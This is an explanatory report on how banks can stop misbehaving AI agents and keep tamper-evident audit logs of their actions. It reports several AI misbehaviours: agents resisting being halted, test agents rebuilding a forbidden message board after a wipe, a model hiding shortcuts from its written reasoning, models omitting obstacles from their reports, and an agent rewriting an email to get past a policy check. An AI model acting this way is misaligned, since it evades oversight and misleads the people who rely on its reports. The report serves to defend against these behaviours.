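A manager with the authority to stop an agent still needs a switch that works, and many organisations may not have one. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that stayed in the analysis. Where a stop was feasible but nobody made one, what was missing for agentic systems was mostly the technical means, not the legal authority. In November, some US banks were tightening the controls on their own agents to keep them from going rogue, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026).

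### Stopping the agent from outside

A bank shouldn't depend on telling an agent to stop, because the model has to interpret the instruction and may not process it until it finishes the current batch. If a forged document has already misled the agent, it may follow the forger's instructions instead of the bank's. Perez adds that a sufficiently capable agent can resist being halted, in controlled tests and now outside them.

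The stop buttons built into agent software are better, but they can fail too. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. All six could report a run as cancelled even though one of its actions took effect afterwards. Five let a person approve an action in advance, but in all five a second action could go ahead while the first was waiting for approval, so a manager who clicked "reject" might be too late to stop it.

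The bank should therefore place the stop at the point where actions take effect. One way is to put a gateway, a small separate program, between the agent and the payment system. Only the gateway holds the payment credential. The agent sends it a request for each payment, and the gateway checks that the agent still has permission before passing the request on. To stop the agent, the duty manager changes one entry from "allowed" to "blocked", and the gateway then refuses any further payments the agent requests.

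Khan built a gate of this kind that blocked every failure in the tests and added about a millisecond to each action, but it works only if every action passes through it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authority at each privileged action, not just at the start of a task. If the gateway checked only at the start of an hour-long batch, a block issued ten minutes in would have no effect until the next batch.

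Stephen T, a fraud specialist who responded to the FSB's draft as an individual, wants the same kind of outside mechanism to enforce spending caps and limits on speed. He also wants firms to protect its settings so that nobody can quietly change the limits. The bank also has to cover every route by which the agent can pay. If the gateway controls bank transfers but not card refunds, a blocked agent can still lose money through refunds.

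### From alarm to restart

Suppose a large bank has an agent that issues refunds to customers, with three sub-agents that look up purchases, write to customers and update the ledger. Stopping it properly takes nine steps:

1. Detect. Monitoring software finds too many refunds that don't match a purchase.
2. Decide. The duty manager, or a rule that the bank set in advance, chooses what to stop.
3. Block new actions. The gateway refuses further refunds.
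4. Revoke credentials and close sessions. The bank cancels the agent's keys and logs it out wherever it is still logged in.
5. Stop the sub-agents. The bank does the same for all three.
6. Deal with actions under way. Staff find every refund that the agent started but did not finish.
7. Move the work. People or simpler software take over the refunds.
8. Preserve the evidence. The bank copies the agent's records and working memory before anyone resets it.
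9. Restart under control. The owner approves the restart once somebody has found and fixed the cause.

The bank blocks the agent at the gateway before revoking its credentials because blocking takes one change in one place. The agent may hold a dozen credentials in systems that different teams run, and cancelling them all takes longer. The bank still has to cancel them, in case the agent has a route that bypasses the gateway.

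A bank can easily revoke only part of an agent's access, because cancelling a password doesn't necessarily end a session that the agent opened with it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that a cancelled credential may also have already produced other credentials, or started work that another system has accepted. Short-lived credentials limit the damage. If they expire after five minutes and can't be renewed, any that the bank overlooks will stop working within five minutes.

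According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, sub-agents can keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped, so the stop signal has to pass down to them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a form of revocation that would do this, in which cancelling one credential cancels every credential derived from it. The bank has to set this up beforehand. If an engineer gave the ledger sub-agent its own permanent key to save time, that key will still work after the main agent's key is cancelled.

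Actions already under way need the most care. Say 60 refunds are in progress when the gateway closes. Forty are waiting in a queue, and the bank can hold them. The payment system has accepted another 15, so staff can only try to recall them. Nobody knows the status of the last five. Staff should not reissue those until the payment system confirms what happened, or some customers could get two refunds.

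The message queue needs a separate block. In Zhu and Wang's example, the operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the credential and sees the agent's process end. All three suggest that the shutdown worked, but another system has already accepted a message from the agent and can still act on it.

The bank should not delete the agent's identity before preserving the evidence. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements. An identity that the bank has only revoked remains a dormant threat, because it may still be registered and other systems may still trust it. The sensible order is to revoke at once, let investigators copy what they need, and then de-provision the identity if an attacker has compromised it.

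A restart can also bring the problem back. In July's incident at OpenAI, agents under test had used shared storage to build a message board they were not supposed to have. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the storage, but within two days newly started agents had built another board (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, *Airlock*, 2026). The halt had removed the agents but left in place the conditions that let them communicate.

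The refund agent should restart with new credentials. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA's OpenShell software automatically replaces an agent's credentials and disables the old ones when it restarts the agent's isolated environment. The bank should also compare the agent's unfinished work with the ledger, since Khan found that some frameworks repeat completed actions when a paused run resumes. The bank could then limit the agent to ten refunds a minute, with staff checking them, before returning it to full speed.

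The law offers firms little help with these later steps. Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and company frameworks on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again.

### Thirty-five minutes or three

Suppose the refund agent makes 200 payments a minute, and a faulty update makes 2% of them wrong, with the bank losing £150 on each wrong payment. The bank loses £600 a minute, so a stop that takes 35 minutes costs £21,000 and one that takes three minutes costs £1,800. In the table, detection runs from the first wrong payment to the alarm, decision from the alarm to the order to stop, and propagation from the order to the last payment that goes out.

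| Part of the stop | Slow stop | Loss | Fast stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 24 minutes | £14,400 | 2 minutes | £1,200 |
| Decision | 9 minutes | £5,400 | 30 seconds | £300 |
| Propagation | 2 minutes | £1,200 | 30 seconds | £300 |
| Total | 35 minutes | £21,000 | 3 minutes | £1,800 |

A bank with the slow stop should work on detection first. Software that raises the alarm after two minutes would save £13,200, more than the combined cost of decision and propagation. Decision would then account for most of the remaining £7,800. Letting the duty manager act alone on written triggers could cut decision time to 30 seconds and save another £5,100. Propagation should come last because speeding it up would save £900.

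Even a slow switch is usually fast enough for payments like these. Zhan and colleagues measured how long their stop commands took to reach the busiest part of a test system. They had allowed for 0.4 seconds, but the slowest 1% took about 2.3 seconds or more. The refund agent makes about eight payments in that time, and most likely none of them would be wrong, but the same delay could be expensive in high-speed trading.

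However, the stop must reach every sub-agent. Suppose it misses one that makes a tenth of the payments. The loss falls to £60 a minute, but everyone believes it is zero. If nobody checks again for eight hours, the bank loses another £28,800, more than it lost during the entire slow stop. Money is therefore better spent on proving that nothing is still running than on making the switch a few seconds faster.

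### Stopping everything or only part

A partial stop suits a fault that staff can locate, but a complete stop is better when nobody understands the agent's behaviour or an attacker may control it. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji recommends that banks first slow the system down, then restrict it, then put a person in the loop, and only then stop it completely. Meghji was chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and now runs an AI company.

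Partial stops go wrong when they stop the wrong part of a system. Zhan and colleagues tested this on a smart-home system. A planning agent supplied a schedule to an assistant, which answered residents' questions and sometimes switched a lamp. A separate automation agent ran two other devices and never read the schedule. The researchers corrupted the schedule and raised the alarm 15 seconds after the assistant began using it. They compared several ways of stopping the damage, averaging five runs of each.

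| What the researchers stopped | Faulty lamp commands after the alarm | Commands from the healthy automation agent | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 10 | Answers from the faulty schedule |
| The faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 10 | Answers from the faulty schedule |
| The faulty agent's whole team | 0 | 10 | Shut down |
| All commands to devices | 0 | 0 | Answers from the faulty schedule |
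| The assistant's permission to use the lamp | 0 | 10 | Answers from the faulty schedule |

Blocking the source achieved nothing because the assistant had already read the schedule. Clearing the queue would have prevented little. Across the smart-home system and seven other workloads, 76 harmful actions were still preventable when the alarm went off, but the agents had issued only one of them. The other 75 would have come from work that had not yet started.

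Withdrawing the lamp permission was the most precise stop, but the assistant went on giving wrong answers. Similarly, if a bank blocks only the refund agent's payments, the agent could keep telling customers that their money is on its way. The bank should probably also withdraw the agent's permission to write to customers.

The precise stop also depends on knowing which agent read what. The researchers' system recorded this for every exchange, and the alarm identified the faulty output. A bank without such records can't tell how far a bad output has spread, and will have to stop more than it needs to.

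The same reasoning applies to the choice between stopping one agent and stopping a whole class. The bank can stop a single agent if the fault lies in that agent's instructions or data, but if the fault lies in something that several agents share, such as a model version, a tool or a credential, it should stop them all. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident. Choosing that intervention requires knowing the cause, which usually nobody does in the first few minutes. The bank could therefore remove the payment permission from all 12 agents that run on the same model, and restore it to each agent as staff clear it.

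### Automatic or human triggers, and the price of false alarms

An automatic trigger acts without waiting minutes for people to decide, but it also produces false alarms. Suppose the refund agent runs around the clock, and software compares each refund with the customer's purchases a few seconds after the money leaves. Normally, 2 refunds in 1,000 fail the comparison for innocent reasons, such as a purchase that has not yet reached the ledger, which works out to an average of 0.4 failures a minute. The faulty update adds four wrong refunds a minute, raising the average to 4.4.

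The bank must choose how many failures within a minute should trigger the stop. The table assumes that failures arrive at random (a Poisson distribution) and that the agent malfunctions four times a year. The yearly costs are the cost of false alarms plus the losses from real malfunctions before the alarm goes off.

| Failures in a minute that trigger a stop | False alarms a year | Average time to detect a real fault | Yearly cost if a false alarm costs £500 | Yearly cost if a false alarm costs £20 |
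|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 408 | 1.6 minutes | £208,000 | £12,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.2 minutes | £21,000 | £6,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.6 minutes | £10,000 | £9,000 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 6.4 minutes | £15,000 | £15,000 |

If a false alarm shuts the agent down completely and costs £500 in delays and staff time, the bank should wait for six failures. If it only slows the agent down for a few minutes and costs £20, the bank should wait for only five, and the yearly cost falls from about £10,000 to £6,000. A cheap partial stop therefore allows a more sensitive trigger, which catches real faults sooner. At the most sensitive setting, the alarm would go off more than once a day, and staff would soon ignore it or switch it off.

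For most payment agents, the bank should probably let software apply a partial stop that is easy to reverse, and leave the complete stop to a person. A person should also make the first decision where a wrong stop is dangerous, as with an agent that defends the bank's network. An attacker who learns what sets off an automatic stop could also use it to halt the bank's refunds.

### Could the switch itself stop payments?

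The AI Consortium is a group from banks, technology companies and universities that meets with the Bank of England and the FCA. In February, some members questioned whether a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Their example was a switch that impedes payments across the financial system by shutting off one system. These are the members' views, not the Bank's.

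Meghji points out that if a single bank takes an AI system offline in the middle of payments or fraud checks, with nothing to replace it, the shutdown is itself an incident. Other industries have known for decades that sudden shutdowns can be dangerous. Perez notes that halting a chemical plant abruptly can cause the very release the halt was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order.

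Partial stops answer much of the objection. If the bank withdraws only the refund agent's power to pay, the bank's other payments continue. Some Consortium members also thought that firms might need controls designed for a specific system, such as predefined circuit breakers, in higher-risk cases. This suggests that they were more concerned about crude switches than about switches in general. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called in September for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

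A kill switch also needs a fallback for when the system is off. In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, Duffus and May (2026) list manual processing, fallback rules, reduced functions and alternative systems as options. They argue that if managers won't disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it, the kill switch "exists only on paper".

Manual processing often can't replace a fast agent, though it is the fallback firms find easiest to write down. If a person needs four minutes for a refund, replacing an agent that makes 200 a minute would take 800 people working at once. The bank needs simpler software as its fallback instead. The software could automatically pay refunds under £50 that exactly match a card purchase, and queue the rest. If that covered 70% of refunds, a 35-minute stop would leave 2,100 customers waiting instead of 7,000. Staff could deal first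 with those who need the money urgently.

The objection still applies where no fallback exists, or where many banks stop at once because they use the same faulty model. A bank can't solve the second problem by designing its own switch well. Breeden said in June that the Bank of England was considering whether banks need "enhanced recovery" for core systems, which would let one bank take over from another (Seers, 2026). Until something like that exists, a bank should not let an agent run a critical payment function unless other software can do the same job.

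### Errors too slow to set off the alarm

A slow failure can cost more than a fast one. If the refund agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, it loses £30 a minute, or £43,200 a day, about twice the cost of the 35-minute incident. An alarm triggered by six failures in a minute would take about 18 days on average to go off, and staff might well dismiss it as one of the year's two false alarms.

The bank can catch this fault by also counting failures over a longer period. On a normal day, about 576 refunds fail the comparison, and chance rarely moves that figure by more than 70. With the fault, about 864 fail. A second trigger at 650 failures a day would catch the fault on the first day. Every important check should run over at least two periods, a short one for sudden failures and a long one for gradual ones.

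Every comparison that a bank makes can miss some errors. Meghji describes a "quiet disaster" in which a model makes thousands of slightly wrong or discriminatory decisions a day for months because nobody is measuring them. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a discussion of a version involving several firms, in which correlated errors may spread gradually and become visible only when somebody compares the firms. If five lenders use a model that undervalues flats above shops, each lender's figures look stable, and none has a reason to stop it.

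Such errors are a good reason to improve monitoring, but the bank will still need a kill switch when it finds them. Participants at one of the Consortium's workshops suggested that firms voluntarily report outputs, which would make it easier to compare firms.

The same workshop proposed a four-step approach to failures that a firm can use on its own: identify the type of failure, find the signals that reveal it, decide the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis, and prepare a control that contains it. For a lending agent that drifts, the signal might be a refusal rate that rises in some postcodes but not in others. The evidence might be a sample of 200 applications that experienced staff decide again. The control would have staff, instead of the agent, decide applications from those postcodes. The bank can write this down in advance, so that a slow error can trigger the control.

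### A test that an examiner could accept

The FSB wants firms to include AI scenarios in their cyber and technology exercises, but Stephen T points out that none of the case studies in its draft shows a firm shutting down a misbehaving agent. His response comes close to specifying a test. He asks for a target time between the decision to deactivate an agent and its full deactivation, revocation that reaches every credential, session, tool and sub-agent, and regular exercises like those for disaster recovery.

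A bank can set its time target from the loss it will accept. If the refund agent's owner accepts £2,000 per incident and losses run at £600 a minute, the bank has three minutes and 20 seconds to stop the agent. The clock should start at the first wrong payment. Stephen T suggests starting it at the decision to stop, which measures how fast the switch works but leaves out the two parts of the slow stop that cost most. The bank should record both times.

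The exercise should use the live agent at a quiet hour. Without telling the people on duty, testers could feed it 20 false refund claims that pay into accounts the bank owns. They should make the first person on the call list unavailable, because that will eventually happen in a real incident.

After the stop, the testers have to show that no credential still works. They take the list of the agent's credentials from the bank's inventory, add those of its sub-agents, and try each one against the system that accepts it, since a dashboard that shows "revoked" is not proof. They should try again an hour later, because a scheduled job may have renewed a credential.

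Cancelling a task can appear to work and still fail a test like this. In a software simulation, Zhu and Wang tried several ways to stop an action that was already scheduled. The action still went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that withdrew the authority without blocking the receiving system. The action was stopped in both runs that withdrew the authority and blocked the receiving system. Their method can return three results: stopped, not stopped, or indeterminate. A bank should use the same three and count "indeterminate" as a failure, because testers have not shown that the agent is off if a system returns no clear status for a credential.

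The record of the exercise might look like this.

| Check | Target | Result | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong refund to alarm | 2 minutes | 1 minute 50 seconds | None |
| Alarm to decision | 30 seconds | 4 minutes: the second manager did not have the right to use the switch | Give both managers the right; retest in two weeks |
| Decision to last payment | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | None |
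| Credentials that no longer work | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14: the ledger sub-agent's key worked for another 40 minutes | Replace it with a key that expires after 5 minutes |
| Refunds under way with a known status | All | All but 2 | Get a status report from the payment system |
| Fallback software running | Within 5 minutes | 3 minutes | None |

The stop took six minutes and ten seconds, so a real fault of this kind would have cost £3,700 instead of the £1,800 the bank had planned for. The surviving key is more serious, because nobody would have known about it without the test.

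An examiner should trust a record of failures and repairs more than a page of perfect results, provided the retest shows the repairs worked. Real stops are also evidence, and Meghji thinks a bank should be able to produce a log of every time it overrode, slowed or shut off a model, and why. The bank should repeat the test at least once a year, and whenever the agent gets a new tool, credential or sub-agent, since any of these can give it a way to act that the last test did not cover. When a supplier hosts the agent, the bank may be able to test only its own side of the connection.

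## Building an audit trail that can reconstruct a decision

After a bank stops an agent, it has to find out which of the agent's past actions were wrong, using records made before anyone suspected a problem. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The paper also proves that if checking a rule requires a field that the log never holds, no number of other entries can show whether the agent followed the rule.

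### One wrong payment, read backwards

Suppose the invoice agent, INV-07, sends payments only to the account number in the bank's contract record. On 3 March it pays a supplier £18,400, and on 2 April the supplier asks where its money is. An investigator starts from the complaint and works back through ten fields.

| Field | What the record holds | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
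| Final outcome | Task marked complete on 3 March; complaint on 2 April | Whether the payment achieved its purpose |
| Approval | Not requested, because the account number matched the contract | Whether a person approved the payment, refused it or never saw it |
| Result | The payment system accepted the order, reference 5250 | Whether the money left the bank |
| Tool and parameters | Payment tool; £18,400; account ending 7731 | Which account the agent asked the system to pay |
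| Data read | The invoice, and version 4 of the contract record | Where the account number came from |
| Instructions | Version 12: "Pay the account in the contract" | Whether the agent ignored good instructions or followed bad ones |
| Model and configuration | The exact model version, settings and list of tools | Whether a recent update caused the error, and which other payments it could affect |
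| Authority | The head of accounts payable, under a standing permission | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Agent identifier | INV-07 | Which agent to stop |
| Time | 3 March, 10:42:07 | Whether the agent paid before or after somebody changed the contract |

INV-07 followed its instructions. The account number on the payment matched version 4 of the contract record, so the investigator now has to find out who wrote version 4. Without the "data read" field, the search would end here, and the bank would probably blame the wrong agent.

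Parameters are easy to leave out. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum fields for agents' audit records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the list includes the action requested but not values such as the recipient. A record that met only this minimum could read "payment requested", which would not distinguish one of INV-07's payments from another.

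The audit trail also has to show what was approved and where the approval came from. Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The firm's policy requires permission from a separate authorisation server, which has none on record for this email. The log entry for the click shows only that the chat software recorded a confirmation under the user's name. The approval entry should therefore come from a system that the agent does not run, and should name the exact recipient and amount. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes also keeping the request that the approver saw. This could show, for example, that the approver saw the supplier's name and £18,400 but no account number, and so did not approve the account number.

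The log needs to record failed attempts as well as successful ones. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and then gets a person's approval. An auditor who saw only the final email could not tell whether the agent had tried to get round the rule.

A gap in the record does not prove that anyone broke a rule. In another case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the authorisation server's log. The permission for one email is missing from every surviving record, but it may have existed. The auditor should report that the surviving records cannot show whether the email was permitted, and should report the lost log as a separate failure.

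### Joining the entries of three agents

The earlier versions of the contract record held a different account number. Another agent, SUP-02, keeps supplier details up to date, and MAIL-01 sorts incoming email. Each has its own log, and the investigator can link the logs only if entries include references to the earlier entries they depend on.

| Entry | Agent | What it did | Earlier entry it names |
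|---|---|---|---|
| M-310 | MAIL-01 | Read an email about new bank details and sent SUP-02 a summary | None: the email started the chain |
| S-087 | SUP-02 | Changed the account number, creating version 4 | M-310 |
| I-552 | INV-07 | Read the invoice and version 4 | S-087 |
| I-553 | INV-07 | Sent £18,400 to the account ending 7731 | I-552 |

The investigator can trace the payment back to the fraudster's email in three steps. The link from SUP-02 back to MAIL-01 is the easier one to record, because MAIL-01 asked SUP-02 to do something. For such a request, Bindschaedler and colleagues store the requesting agent's identity, the entry in which it made the request, and how much authority it passed on.

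The link from INV-07 back to SUP-02 is harder to trace. The two agents worked on separate tasks, days apart, and are connected only because one wrote a record that the other read. A shared task number would not capture this link, so the contract database has to store each version with the log entry for the change that created it. Nian and colleagues point out that ordinary traces show what each step did but not what it relied on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes links of this kind as the most expensive part of a log to record and search at scale. A bank could start by recording them for the data that controls where money goes, such as account numbers and payment limits.

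Matching entries by time is a poor substitute, because clocks differ between systems and a busy bank may log several steps a second.

The bank also has to keep what each agent passed on. If the email came from a domain registered the day before and MAIL-01 left this out of its summary, SUP-02's log would contain nothing suspicious. Ramasamy argues that accurate explanations of two individual agents do not add up to an explanation of the pair, since the error can arise between them. He wants firms to be able to show what the agents passed on, left out or changed at each hand-off. For MAIL-01, that means storing both the original email and the summary.

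### Making changes visible

The agent should not write its own log, because a forged document that misleads the agent could then corrupt the log too. The harness, the software that runs the model and operates its tools, can write the log instead. It handles every request and result, so it can record both without relying on the model.

The storage should be append-only, so software can add entries but not change or delete them. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 already sets a similar requirement for US brokers, who must keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with a time-stamped history of every change and deletion.

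An administrator with enough access might still get round the storage settings and alter an entry. Hash chaining makes the change visible but does not prevent it. Each entry carries a digest, a short value that software calculates from the entry's content and the previous entry's digest. In this simplified version, the software adds the number in the entry to the previous digest, divides the sum by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new digest.

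| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest | Own digest after a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract read: account ending 7731 | 0 | 68 | 37 |
| 2 | Payment drafted: £18,400 | 68 | 38 | 7 |
| 3 | Payment sent: reference 5250 | 38 | 50 | 19 |

An employee who wants to hide the fraud changes 7731 to 4402, the supplier's real account. The digest of entry 1 becomes 37, but entry 2 still lists 68 as the previous digest, so the chain breaks. The employee can repair it by recalculating every later digest, as in the last column, but the chain then ends in 19 instead of 50. If the bank gave the number 50 to its outside auditor on the evening of 3 March, the auditor can prove that somebody rewrote the log.

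Dividing by 97 would be useless in practice, because 7828 leaves the same remainder as 7731. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry carried that entry's digest. Sealing the log in batches of 100 exposed those changes too. Neither method could expose a complete alternative log that was internally consistent. Detecting one required a digest stored outside the system.

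They stored theirs on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. This is most useful in disputes between firms that have not agreed on a neutral record-keeper. They consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for a bank's internal audits. The whole system took a median of about 48 millionths of a second per entry, so a bank can't reasonably object that tamper protection would slow its agents down.

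### An unaltered log can still be false

A digest shows that an entry has not changed since the harness wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the harness recorded everything. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. All 28 records still passed the hash-chain check.

Records can also have accidental gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, rejections for this or a similar reason left gaps in 19 records that still looked complete. Of the 16 frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

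Careful reading is a weak defence against altered records. Dai and colleagues gave readers a mix of clean records and records with one careful alteration. An AI model caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Another model caught 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the clean records.

Comparing two independent records worked much better. The researchers kept a separate log, outside the harness's control, of what the harness exchanged with the model and what it did on the computer. They then looked for entries that appeared in only one log. In one test, with rules fixed in advance, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries flagged none of 84 clean records. The test used short coding tasks, so the rates could differ for payment agents.

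Banks have an advantage because their payment systems already keep an independent record to check the agent's log against. If the payment system lists 412 payments from INV-07 on one day and the agent's log lists 411, the bank has found a gap in the log before any supplier complains. If the log lists a payment that the payment system doesn't, that payment either failed or never existed. The bank should check every day for payments missing from either record.

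Zhao and colleagues prove that records written only by the party under audit can never establish that every action had a proper approval, because that party could have left an action out. A single payment without an approval disproves the claim if the approval log is complete. A bank that wants to tell an examiner that "a person approves every payment above £10,000" therefore needs complete lists of both payments and approvals, and neither should come from the agent's own software.

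### What the agent writes about itself

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act and a report when they finish. Both can omit what mattered, so they are risky to use as an audit trail, even though they are already in plain English.

In October 2026, Google described a training run that had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The model had therefore learned to write about shortcuts less without taking fewer. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

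This was a small run and not part of any production model, so 36.4% is not the error rate of an agent a bank can buy. But even at the start of training, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. A bank that reads an agent's reasoning usually cannot know what pressures shaped that reasoning.

Reports on finished work have a similar weakness. In tests in November, OpenAI found that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

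If INV-07 had this fault, it might fail to open a contract, pay the invoice anyway and report "Invoice checked and paid". The harness's log would show "file not found" one step before the payment. An investigator should always check the agent's report against the tool results.

Recorded reasoning is still worth having. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* showed that a second model, even a weaker one, could catch a model cheating on coding tasks by reading its chain of thought, and that this could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Anthropic uses reasoning transcripts cautiously when it investigates its own and other companies' models. It also looks at what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

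An investigator can learn more from what the agent wrote than from what it left out. If INV-07 wrote "the account number changed last week, but it matches the contract", the investigator learns where to look next and that the change was in the material the model had read. If INV-07 didn't mention the change, that isn't evidence that the model missed it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the agent's reasoning out of their log because its form varies between models, it can raise privacy and intellectual property problems, and a provider's contract may forbid storing it. But the FSB's draft suggests logging it where appropriate. A reasonable compromise is to store the reasoning where the contract allows, separately from the main log, and to label it as the agent's statement.

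### Running the agent again

Giving INV-07 the same invoice again won't reliably show what it did in March. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random from the likely ones. The provider may also have updated the model since March, and the contract database now holds the corrected account number. Longer tasks are less likely to repeat exactly. If each of 40 steps had a 99% chance of coming out the same, the whole run would repeat only about 67% of the time.

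A rerun is more useful as an experiment. The bank could restore the recorded inputs and run the payment 100 times. If INV-07 paid the fraudster every time, the process around it would need to change. If it did so three times, the error would be rare but may have affected other payments. Either result would show how the agent tends to behave, but the log is still the only evidence of what happened on 3 March.

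Ramasamy wants human reviewers to be able to "replay the decision path" from primary evidence. The bank can do this without running the model, by stepping through the recorded entries and opening each document the agent read.

### How much to keep, and for how long

The minimum periods in law differ by a factor of 12.

| Rule | Records it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months |
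| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers' order records and business communications | Three years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers' main ledgers and daily trade records | Six years |
| EU Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation | Investment firms' orders and transactions | Five years |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | High-frequency traders' orders | Five years |

An agent may take 40 steps before it places an order. The trading rules cover the order, but they predate agents and do not specify what firms should do with the searches and drafts that led to it. A firm that keeps the order for five years but the steps for only six months will later be able to show what the agent bought, but not what it read first. It is safer to keep the steps that determined the order for as long as the order itself.

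None of these periods applies to INV-07, which is not a high-risk system and does not trade. The bank can base its own period on how late a dispute could arise. In England, a supplier generally has six years to sue over an unpaid invoice.

Keeping everything for six years could conflict with the limits that data protection law puts on an agent's logs. Confidentiality matters too, because anyone who can read a fraud agent's log can see which customers the bank suspects.

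A bank can reduce the conflict by separating the record of a decision from the documents behind it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that encrypts sensitive content and calculates the hash chain from digests of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content but keeps the entry, and adds another to record the erasure. The chain still verifies, so the bank can still prove that the agent refused a loan on a certain date after it has erased the applicant's bank statements.

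The design of Bindschaedler and colleagues also limits what an auditor sees. Each entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives only three keys. But the system derives those keys from a master key for the whole batch, so if a court orders the bank to hand over the master key, every entry in the batch becomes readable. Deleting one entry's key does not erase the entry, because the system can recalculate the key from the master key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys always satisfies data protection law.

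Erasure also destroys evidence the bank may need. If a customer complains, the bank should suspend erasure of that customer's records on the same day. If the bank has already erased the content, it can use a digest to check whether a file the customer supplies is identical to the one the agent read, but it can't recover the file from the digest.

The independent record needs much less detail. Zhao and colleagues recommend including only the fields needed to check the claim. For example, a payment gateway could record the agent, recipient, amount, time and approval without storing the invoice.

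### Finding the right 40 steps

Storage space is rarely a good reason to keep less. A bank whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, with 40 steps per task and 5 kilobytes per step, would produce 2 gigabytes a day and about 3.7 terabytes in five years, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. An independent record like the one Dai and colleagues kept would add considerably to this. Theirs took up 2.78 times the space of the records it checked. They put the necessary minimum at 1.08 times, which would roughly double the bank's total.

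The log will be much bigger if the bank stores everything the agent sends the model at each step, because an agent typically resends all it has gathered so far. The fortieth step alone would take 200 kilobytes, and the five-year total would reach about 75 terabytes. The bank can avoid this by storing each document once and referring to it by its digest.

Reading the record is much harder. The same bank logs 400,000 steps a day, and a person who read one every ten seconds, seven hours a day, would need 159 working days to get through them. Reading the 40 steps of one task would take less than seven minutes, so nearly all the difficulty is in finding the right task.

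Storing log data in separate, searchable fields makes specific events much easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and compared text search with search by field. When they looked for one particular safety check, the text search returned 79 entries, of which one was correct, while the field search returned only the correct one. When they checked whether an agent had delegated a destructive action, the text search returned 13 entries, again with one correct. They chose the questions themselves and compared their system with a plain text log, so a good commercial search tool would probably narrow the gap. But a text search for a word like "approval" can return every entry that has an approval field.

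The investigator of the £18,400 payment will need such a search almost immediately, to find which other suppliers' account numbers SUP-02 changed because of an email. Searching for the account ending 7731 would miss every case in which the fraudster used a different account. A search for changes by SUP-02 that trace back to an email would find them all, if the bank recorded the links.

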